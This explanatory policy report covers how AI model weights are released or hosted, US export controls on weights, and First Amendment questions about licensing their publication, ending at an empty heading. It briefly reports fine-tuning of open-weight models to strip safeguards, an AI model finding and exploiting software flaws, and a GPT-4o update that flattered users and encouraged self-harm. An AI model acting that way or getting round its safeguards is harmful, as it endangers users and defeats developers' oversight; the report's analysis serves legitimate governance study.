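# Regulating the release of AI model weights and access to closed AI models

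## Model weights, open-source code and hosted access

How AI developers release a model determines who can use it, who can change it and who can stop its use later. Some developers publish the model for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access. Governments have begun to take an interest in both practices, largely because they fear hacking. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the American AI company Anthropic said that AI can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

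Public debate tends to conflate three subjects: the publication of models, flaws in open-source software (the freely shared code on which much of the internet runs), and access to models that stay on a company's servers. The subjects overlap in practice because both published and hosted models can find flaws in open-source code, but what a law can control differs for each.

### What weights are

A model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of an architecture, which is a fixed plan of arithmetic operations, and weights, which are the numbers those operations use. It contains no written rules about language or code. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown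 University, describes the finished weights as the parameters by which a model maps an input, such as a question, to an output.

Anyone who has the weights and the architecture can run the model without the training data or the machines that did the training. The weights are valuable because copying them is much faster and cheaper than training a model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* gives the size of the download as about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a hard drive from an ordinary electronics shop.

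Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the licence may restrict how they use it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives other people only hosted access, which means they send prompts to a server and receive replies. Programmers usually do this through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 needed at least eight specialised processors, even at reduced numerical precision. The processors alone cost about 200,000 dollars. Kimi K3 is roughly seven times larger. Small models run on a personal computer, and someone without the hardware for a large open-weight model can rent it or buy access from another company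 that hosts the model. Cost still reduces the number of people who can use the largest open-weight models, and for this reason Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

### What a download allows

A company that hosts its own model keeps control over it. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke an account, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. Customers therefore depend on the host. The version behind an API can change without notice, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, and customers must send private data to someone else's machine.

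Once someone downloads the weights, none of those controls apply to that copy. The holder can run it offline, keep the same version indefinitely and keep the prompts private. This is an advantage for a hospital with confidential records, and Tse and colleagues count it among the main benefits of open weights.

The holder of a model's weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. People use fine-tuning to improve a model's grasp of a minority language or adapt it to a specialised profession, but it can also weaken a model's trained refusals to help with harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Filters are even easier to remove, because they are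 separate programs that a host runs to screen prompts and replies. The host's customers cannot reach these programs, but anyone running a downloaded copy of the model can leave them out.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI could have stopped distributing the file, which would have made it harder to find but would not have affected existing copies.

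Advocates of open release accept most of this. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open models, describes released weights as "beyond the original developer's control". It argues that closed models can also fail, through break-ins or misuse that outsiders cannot detect. That is right, although a company that hosts its model can at least monitor its use and intervene if it notices a problem in time. Anthropic, which hosts its models, wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that perfect resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards is probably not possible for any provider today.

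### Why "open source" promises less for a model

Meta has long called its downloadable Llama models "open-source AI". The term "open source" comes from software, where it has a settled meaning. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into a form it can run. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone read, change and share it.

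Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compared Llama 3.2 with the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition. Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and it prohibited certain uses. The definition allows neither restriction. Meta could have fixed both problems by rewriting the licence, but it also withheld the training data, which was a more fundamental problem. The definition requires developers to supply a program in the form best suited to making changes, and weights alone are not that form. Programmers did not write the weights, so they cannot open the file and correct the line that causes a bad answer.

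Open-source code and model weights differ in what outsiders can do with them. Intel and AMD write code for their own chips and contribute it to the Linux project, which benefits every Linux user. Apple built Darwin, the system underneath macOS, on code that other people had shared. Nobel and colleagues argue that weights without training data support neither kind of work, because an outsider can adjust the model but cannot rebuild it on a new architecture or trace a defect to its cause. Their argument is persuasive about repair but much less reassuring about misuse, because removing safeguards requires no training data and, by the same three authors' estimate, costs less than 200 dollars.

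### The range between closed and open

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a scale. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) divides it into seven levels, from a model that only its developer can use to one released with everything that went into it. The steps at which something leaves the developer's possession matter most for legal purposes.

With plain hosted access, the model weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer may serve any paying customer or only a few chosen organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Hosted fine-tuning goes a little further by letting customers upload examples, which the developer uses to train a variant of the model on its own servers. The weights still aren't released, and the developer can refuse the examples. OpenAI, for instance, bars some kinds of material from the training data that customers upload.

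A developer can also let only approved users download a model's weights, but this restriction lasts only as long as every recipient keeps the weights private. When Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, it promised to grant access case by case to academic and other researchers. Brammer records that the weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests. From then on, LLaMA was in practice an open-weight model, despite Meta's policy.

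The next step is to let the public download the weights. Moonshot does this with Kimi K3, although its licence requires high-revenue companies that resell access to the model to make a separate agreement. In the most open releases, the developer also publishes the training data and code. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents such a release, with weights and code under a standard open-source licence and training data that anyone can obtain.

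A "gated" download does not necessarily limit who can obtain a model's weights. Apertus's weights are gated on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but the gate only records that the user has agreed to a use policy. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes many gates on the site as simpler still, with users agreeing to share a username and an email address. When nobody checks the applicants, a gated download is effectively public, and a law that treated it as "restricted access" would do little to control who gets the weights.

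### How a software flaw gets repaired

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method or program for using it, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Most vulnerabilities begin as ordinary mistakes, and some go unnoticed for decades.

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program confirms that it is real and reports it privately to the program's maintainers. They write and release a patch, somebody publishes an advisory, and users install the new version. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the convention that the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is released if that comes sooner. In a typical case from the update, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices, and built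 an exploit that would have let an attacker pass off a fake bank website as the real one. The maintainers patched the flaw, and Anthropic held back its full technical analysis in the meantime.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the time between a patch's publication and its installation the patch gap. Users are at risk during this gap because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old version of the software with the new one. For the Firefox browser, which updates itself, the median time from a public fix to the release containing it was 19 days in the paper's sample. Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, takes about a week to offer a patch to 90 per cent of a fleet and forces a restart only on day 11. Attackers used to need weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, but the language model Mythos Preview produced its first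 Firefox exploit in just under an hour.

Publishing a software flaw also helps attackers for a while, but it is defensible because it prompts a repair. Maintainers learn what to fix and face a deadline for fixing it, and users learn that they need the update. As more users install the update, the published information becomes less useful to attackers.

Publishing model weights does not start the kind of repair process that publishing source code does. A maintainer has no single defect to remove, because the ability that worries governments, such as skill at hacking, is often what makes the model useful to defenders. Outside researchers may find faults in a published model, and the developer may train a better version, but the new file does not replace copies of the old one. Tse and colleagues observe that a host can roll out a fix to everybody, whereas an update to an open-weight model works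 only where people choose to adopt it. Users also have less reason to adopt a safety update than a software patch, which protects the person who installs it. The safety update mostly protects other people, including from criminals who have a working copy and every reason to refuse the update.

An open-weight model can still help repair other software. The industry letter emphasizes this, and defenders do run such models on their own code to look for flaws. Any repairs are made to that code and leave the model's weights unchanged.

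### Five questions for comparing the rules

Laws in this field apply to different acts: publishing a model's weights, hosting the model, finding flaws in it, and using it. Weights are published once, usually by a company that a regulator can identify, so a rule against publication has to take effect beforehand. Hosting is continuous, so an authority can intervene at any time. The people who find flaws are often well-meaning researchers. Millions of people use models, and the law mostly addresses harmful use after the harm is done, through computer crime statutes.

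The other four questions concern what is possible after release: whether anyone can undo it, whether the supplier can monitor use, whether the recipient can make changes, and who can make repairs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists similar properties that distinguish downloadable weights, including customisability and the inability to withdraw access or monitor use. It leaves out repair, where models and software differ most.

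| Question | Flaw in open-source software | Open-weight model | Closed model with hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which act can the law reach? | Finding the flaw, reporting it, publishing it, exploiting it | Publishing the weights; later, hosting or using a copy | Serving customers; using the service |
| Can anyone undo the act? | Nobody can withdraw the information, but an installed patch makes it harmless | No, existing copies remain | Largely: the host can end access, though replies already sent remain |
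| Can the supplier see use? | No | No, unless people use the supplier's own hosted copy | Yes, to the extent that it keeps and reads records |
| Can the recipient alter the thing? | Yes, in full | Yes, by fine-tuning; rebuilding it also takes the data and training code | Only as far as the host permits |
| Who can repair it? | The maintainers or anyone with the code, after which users must install the patch | The developer or others can issue a new version, which holders may ignore | The host, for every customer at once |

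### How 2026 joined the three subjects

Within four months, a closed model's ability to find flaws in open-source code had drawn the US government into both software repair and model access. The same ability had also brought the publishers of open weights into the debate.

- **7 April.** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. It gave access to a group of large companies and to more than 40 other organisations, which were to find and fix flaws in their own and in open-source software.
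- **2 June.** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It ordered a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a voluntary scheme for government access to "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold, before their wider release.
- **12 June.** The US government issued an export directive against foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as DW reported.
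- **24 July.** Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published their letter against premature restrictions on open-weight models.
- **4 August.** White House staff went through the voluntary testing framework with selected companies. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the unpublished text applies only to closed models.

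## US export controls and the publication of weights

Export controls are the US government's main power over who may receive a model's weights. Cremean (2026) defines them as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President this authority. The Commerce Department exercises most of it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian items that also have military uses. These regulations are much stricter about private transfers than about publication, so a company may need a licence to email a file to a foreign customer but not to post the same file publicly.

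### From the file to the licence

Before sending model weights abroad, a company must determine whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover them, how the Commerce Control List classifies them, and whether that classification requires a licence for the intended recipient. If it does, the company applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before deciding.

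The EAR apply to nearly everything inside the United States, to American-made items wherever they are, and to some foreign products. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, for instance, the Commerce Department can control a chip made in Taiwan because the factory used American equipment.

BIS has long counted making software available for download outside the United States as an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It did not count letting foreigners use software on an American server if they could not download it, but the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models put that position in doubt.

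If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign employee in California, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's own country, even though nothing has left the United States. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* shows how much depends on the recipient. Technical information may need no licence when shared with a Canadian in Canada, but sharing the same information with a South African in the United States may count as a deemed export.

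Once the company knows that the EAR cover its file, it checks the Commerce Control List for an entry that describes the file. Each entry has a short code. In 4E091, the entry that Commerce created for model weights in 2025, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (a D would mean software). Anything that no entry describes falls into a residual class called EAR99. Since November 2026 the list has had no entry for the weights of general-purpose models, so they are normally classified as EAR99.

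Exporters can send EAR99 items to most of the world without a licence. They still need one if the destination is under embargo, the recipient is on a restricted list, or they know of a prohibited use, such as work on missiles or chemical weapons. Listed items need a licence for more destinations, shown in a chart of countries, unless an exception in the EAR applies. Commerce can also send a company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export, even if the list doesn't require one.

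The company makes the first judgement on all of this and bears the risk of getting it wrong. Civil liability is strict, as Just Security points out, so the government need not show that the company meant to break the rules. The EAR place the duty on the exporter, the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" what leaves the country. That definition fits a company that emails its weights to a customer, but it fits less well when a company posts them online, because the company then controls only the upload.

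### Why posting the file changes the answer

The EAR do not cover published information or software. Under section 734.7, an unclassified item counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. According to Just Security, the exclusion exists because controlling widely available information would be futile and would obstruct research and public debate.

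This exclusion takes a published file outside the EAR altogether, so its classification on the control list, the recipient's nationality and the country of destination no longer matter. BIS would ordinarily treat posting weights for foreigners to download as an export, but posting them for everybody also publishes them, which removes any licence requirement.

A company that sends controlled weights abroad without a licence has still broken the law if it later publishes them. Some releases described as "open" also do not count as published. Meta's first LLaMA release did not, because it was limited to approved researchers who were not free to pass the weights on. A gated download probably does count if everyone who requests access receives it.

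Licences that restrict use, such as Kimi K3's, are harder to classify. The regulation covers restrictions on redistributing material, which suggests that a limit on commercial use does not matter, but it was worded long before model licences existed.

The reason for the exclusion applies better to scientific papers than to model weights. Once a paper is widely available, stopping one more copy at the border achieves nothing. The same is true of weights after their release, but the exclusion also protects the release itself, when only one company holds the file and a control could still work.

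### Encryption and gun files

Commerce has twice decided that publishing a file should not automatically exempt it from the EAR. The first case was encryption software. In the 1990s the US government wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreign adversaries, so it kept export controls on encryption code even when the author had posted it online. It relaxed this policy in 2000, allowing programmers to publish encryption source code after emailing its web address, or a copy, to Commerce and the National Security Agency.

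In 2021 Commerce stopped requiring even an email notice for most encryption source code. It now requires notice only for "non-standard" cryptography, meaning methods that are proprietary or unpublished and that no recognised standards body has approved. Once source code meets these conditions, the EAR no longer covers it or the compiled program built from it.

The other case is closer to model weights. Since 2020 the EAR have covered files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, even after someone posts them on the internet, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. Posting such a file on an open website therefore requires a licence. Weights are similar in that a machine can run them without a skilled reader to interpret them.

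If Commerce copied the encryption exception for AI, anyone releasing weights would have to tell the government what they had released and where to find it, but officials could not refuse the release. A rule modelled on the exception for gun files would require permission beforehand. Commerce made both exceptions by regulation, without a new Act of Congress.

### The rise and repeal of 4E091

The United States has put the weights of general-purpose AI models on its export control list once. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of certain advanced closed models.

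The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a licence requirement for every destination, with a presumption that the government would refuse. The law firm King & Spalding noted that a new foreign direct product rule extended the control to the weights of models trained outside the United States on advanced chips made with American technology or equipment.

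A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data. Meta trained the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than two-fifths of the threshold. One of the largest open-weight models of 2024 would therefore have fallen outside the controls based on its training compute alone.

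Entry 4E091 excluded open-weight models of any size. BIS reasoned at the time that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the exclusion for leaving most open development outside the controls. That is accurate, but removing the exclusion alone would have changed little, because Section 734.7 already exempted published weights from every entry on the control list.

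A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could lawfully have published them for everyone, including the governments that the rule was meant to keep from having them. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid applying for a licence, but the rule depended on those commercial interests to keep the most capable weights private.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. An agency generally has to issue another regulation to remove an existing one, so the press release did not repeal the rule, though many people thought it did.

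The legal position stayed unclear for a year and a half. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had said it planned to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and replace them with something simpler.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, examined the press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that Commerce had published two versions, one that "announced" a rescission and another that "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that the Diffusion Rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished the rulemaking. GAO concluded that the policy of non-enforcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to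 Congress.

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule mainly about chips. BIS stated that it had never enforced the earlier rule. As of December 2026, 4E091 is no longer in force. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms that the new rule deleted it, although BIS kept a few of the older provisions on chips.

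### What Commerce could still do

Commerce could quickly restore a control on private transfers. The 2018 Act allows it to change the EAR without first inviting public comment, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on that power in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Commerce could write a new entry for weights, or send is-informed letters to the few companies with the most capable models.

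The Commerce Department also has a temporary classification, the 0Y521 series, for items not yet on the control list. The Y is a placeholder for the item's category, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. Commerce can use the series, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, for an item that gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign policy reasons. Exporting the item then requires a licence for every destination except Canada. The classification lasts a year, with limited extensions while the government seeks other countries' agreement to a permanent control.

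In January 2020 Commerce applied export classification 0D521 to AI software that helped users train a neural network to recognise objects, such as vehicles and houses, in satellite and aerial images. Weights with an unexpected military use would be a natural candidate for the same classification.

None of these measures would stop a company from publishing its weights. A new entry, an is-informed letter and a 0Y521 classification apply only to items that the EAR cover, and the EAR do not cover published weights. A company that posted its weights after receiving a letter might face a long dispute with Commerce over whether the licence requirement applied before the file became public, though the text of the exclusion favours the company.

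To require a licence for public release, Commerce would have to put weights back on the control list and add them to the exceptions in section 734.7, which already cover encryption and files for making guns. The control list entry would need a threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a score on a hacking test, and would have to survive a free-speech challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

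In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reviewed policy options for widely available model weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* listed export controls on weights alongside outright prohibitions and staged release. It warned that the risks would persist if other countries with capable developers did not adopt similar restrictions.

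Using export law raises a further difficulty, because an American company cannot post a file for Americans only unless it checks who is downloading it. Another Just Security article, on blanket bans on software exports, argues that controls on open models would force developers to make such checks and so destroy open access. That seems right for any rule that requires a licence for foreign downloads. Such a rule would in practice restrict publishing within the United States, and it would do little about misuse by people there.

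### One file in four situations

Suppose an American company has trained a capable general-purpose model and kept the weights private. It emails the weights to a firm in India, then shows them to an Indian engineer in its California office. Later it posts them for anyone to download. A company in another country fine-tunes the published weights and posts its own version. The table shows how export controls apply to each of these acts under the current rules and under two possible changes.

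| What happens | Rules in December 2026 | If Commerce listed weights again | If Commerce also ended the published exclusion for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company emails the weights to a foreign firm | Usually no licence, unless the recipient, use or destination is off limits or Commerce has sent a letter | Licence needed, unless an exception applies | Licence needed, unless an exception applies |
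| It shows them to a foreign employee in the United States | Usually no licence | Possibly, depending on nationality and on what the employee receives | Possibly, on the same grounds |
| It posts them for download | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |
| A foreign company fine-tunes and reposts them | No licence | No licence for the public version | Only if the rule also covers versions made abroad |

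The employee's access to the weights would be a deemed export only if it released technology. A glance at a screen full of numbers would reveal nothing useful, but permission to copy the file or load it into other software could count as a release. The answer would also depend on whether Commerce classified weights as technology, as it did in 4E091, or as compiled software, because the deemed-export rule applies to technology and source code but not to compiled programs. The rule would not apply to an employee with permanent residence in the United States, who would not count as a foreign person.

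In the last case, the foreign company starts with a file that the EAR no longer cover and makes a new version on its own machines. If it kept that version private, a revived foreign direct product rule could restrict later transfers, provided the company had used chips that the rule covers. Once the company posts the new version, the exclusion for published material applies again. Even if Commerce ended the exclusion, it would have to enforce a licence requirement against a company that might have no staff, assets or customers in the United States.

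### Where controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that a dangerous activity has to pass through and that a government can block. The published file is a poor chokepoint because every copy is as good as the original. Better chokepoints are the weights before release, the chips that train and run models, and the expert help that a developer needs.

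Export controls are workable for the weights of an American closed model because one company holds them, has a legal presence in the United States, and wants to keep them private for its own reasons. The Commerce Department could require a licence for any transfer of these weights abroad without affecting published models. The requirement would cover private sales and transfers to foreign partners, but it would not prevent a deliberate public release.

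A model from a Chinese laboratory is a harder test of Khawam's argument. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) records that Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July. If Moonshot had been an American company, the Commerce Department could easily have intervened during those eleven days. But the company and the weights were in China, so Moonshot needed nothing from the US government to upload them.

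An American who downloads Kimi K3 and sends it to a friend abroad is sharing published weights, which the EAR do not cover. ECCN 4E091 would not have covered them either. Its foreign direct product rule could have applied to weights trained abroad on specified chips, but only if the model was closed.

Export controls could still apply to chips and expertise. According to GAO, the 2018 Act also allows the President to regulate some high-risk activities of US persons. These could in principle include help that American engineers give to a foreign laboratory. Commerce already required a licence to send the most advanced chips to companies headquartered in China. But until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in a data centre outside China, because BIS did not treat remote computing as an export.

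The November rule closes part of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre abroad that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement continues after the sale, so a data centre that takes on such customers later may need a licence too. Centres that already serve them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

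This is the strongest support for Khawam's position, since a laboratory cannot publish a model that it lacks the computing power to train. But the control works slowly and affects only future models, not weights that are already public. A laboratory may also have enough chips in China, bought legally or otherwise, to keep training models. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, too short a time to show whether it delays anyone.

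Foreign models also limit what the United States can achieve by restricting its own companies. According to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under a permissive licence the day after Commerce's June order against Anthropic's models. Foreign users therefore had another capable model to turn to, which no American official could withdraw. The timing does not show that the order caused the release, which must have taken months to prepare, or that GLM-5.2 was as capable as the models Anthropic had switched off.

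Chip controls are weaker still against someone who only wants to run a published model. The November rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to add up the power of different chips. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 can hold the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3, and a few more would provide working space. A Chinese company could rent that many abroad and stay far below the limit.

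## Free speech limits on licensing the release of weights

If the Commerce Department ended the published exclusion for weights, an American developer would need the government's permission before posting a model for download. Requiring permission before someone can publish speech is called a prior restraint, and US courts strike down prior restraints more readily than almost any other limit on speech. But the courts have not settled whether weights are speech.

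### Permission before publication

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts apply the same rule to the states. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed an order closing a Minneapolis newspaper that published scandal, which the state had treated as a public nuisance. The state could not block future issues, although people the newspaper had attacked could still sue for libel.

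Whether the government acts before or after publication matters in practice. A prosecutor who charges someone over a publication has to prove the case at trial, and anyone can read the words in dispute. A licensing official can suppress the same words by refusing permission or not answering, and the public never learns what it missed. Officials also take more blame for approving something harmful than for refusing something harmless.

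The rule has exceptions. In *Near*, the Court accepted that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the government tried to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the resulting test as requiring the government to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979 a federal judge found the danger great enough to order *The Progressive* magazine not to print an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information.

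Courts prefer punishing unlawful speech after publication to blocking it in advance, an approach that works better for newspapers than for model weights. A fine or prison sentence might deter the next developer, but people could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

### How courts have treated computer code

The Supreme Court has never decided when computer code counts as speech. The closest rulings come from federal appeals courts, whose decisions are binding only within their own region, or "circuit".

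In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. As Alan Rozenshtein recounted in Lawfare in 2024, the State Department refused him permission to share either the source code or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that both were speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for him, finding the licensing rules unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and offered applicants no meaningful review in court.

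The Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion a few months later so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. *Bernstein* is the case most like a challenge to a licence for weights, but the withdrawn opinion binds no court, even in California, where most of the large American AI companies are based.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) began when Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It also said that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful. *Junger* still binds courts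 in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more useful to a government that wants to restrict weights. The hacker magazine *2600* had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit treated the program as speech and did not limit this to code that people can easily read. It noted that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But it upheld an order to take the program down because the law targeted what the program did on a computer, not what it expressed. *Corley* remains binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

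In both cases the judges applied "intermediate scrutiny". Under this test, the government must show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and that it does not burden much more speech than necessary. Rules aimed at the content of speech usually face "strict scrutiny", which few survive. The government must then show that the rule is the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

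### The 3D-printed gun cases

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that publishes files for 3D-printed guns, has fought the longest of these disputes. It sued after the State Department ordered it to take its files down in 2013. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016 to suspend the federal rules while the case continued, partly because any files posted in the meantime would stay online for good. The same reasoning would help a government trying to block a release of weights during a lawsuit. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), in a law journal at the University of Richmond, notes that the parties settled before any court finally resolved the First Amendment question.

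New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute such files to people who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers, and Defense Distributed challenged that law too. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled for the state. Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the First Amendment covers some computer code but not code that is purely functional and has no actual or intended expressive use. The court set out a five-factor test for telling the two apart, and found that Defense Distributed's complaint gave too few facts about its files to show that the First Amendment covers them.

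*Junger* and *Corley* first treat code as speech, then consider its function when deciding how much regulation to allow. The Third Circuit considers function at the start, so a challenger who cannot show an expressive use loses before the government has to justify the regulation. According to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*, Defense Distributed's petition relies on this conflict between the appeals courts. The Supreme Court's docket for *No. 26-184* (2026) shows that the petition arrived on 10 August and the Court asked New Jersey to respond on 24 September. The state then sought an extension until 25 November.

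### Whether weights are speech

Some commenters in NTIA's 2024 review wanted weights to have the protection that courts have given open-source software. One argument for this is that developers choose the training data, decide how a model should behave and publish the result, often so that other researchers can study it. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, compares such choices to an editor's and adds that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. Barthold is defending a model's outputs, but the editorial argument applies at least as well to the weights, where those choices take effect. Michel Paradis went further in Lawfare in 2024, arguing that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" themselves because they are models of expressive activity, in which case strict scrutiny would apply.

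The opposing argument is that weights are instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write in readable languages, discuss with one another and learn in graduate courses. They think it probably does not protect the weights, because people don't discuss trillions of numbers one by one or use them to convey ideas to each other. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans contain both artistic choices and structural requirements, and note that a city can regulate the fire exits even though an architect drew them.

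Mark and Scher also liken weights to compiled code, the machine-readable form of a program, but they overstate *Bernstein* when they read it as denying protection to such code. The Ninth Circuit panel left compiled code undecided because Bernstein had asked only about source code, and the Second Circuit's remark about a novel in ones and zeros suggests that compiled code can be protected. Whether people can read a file also does little to settle whether it is speech. A digital photograph is plainly speech, though it is also a list of numbers that no one reads.

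A better distinction is that a photograph's file always produces the picture the photographer chose, while weights produce replies that nobody chose. Peter Salib similarly argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that a chatbot can say almost anything, including things that neither its developer nor its user has thought. He still sees limits on what the government may do, because the First Amendment also restricts rules on tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers, though less strictly. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

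The argument that weights are mainly functional is the stronger one, but it does not by itself exempt a licensing law from First Amendment review. A court that followed *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny, and so might one that regarded weights as a tool for speech. The law would avoid First Amendment review only if a court put weights wholly outside the amendment's protection. The Third Circuit's test makes that possible, although a developer could avoid Defense Distributed's mistake by showing how researchers use published weights to demonstrate and compare their methods.

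### Building safeguards into a licence

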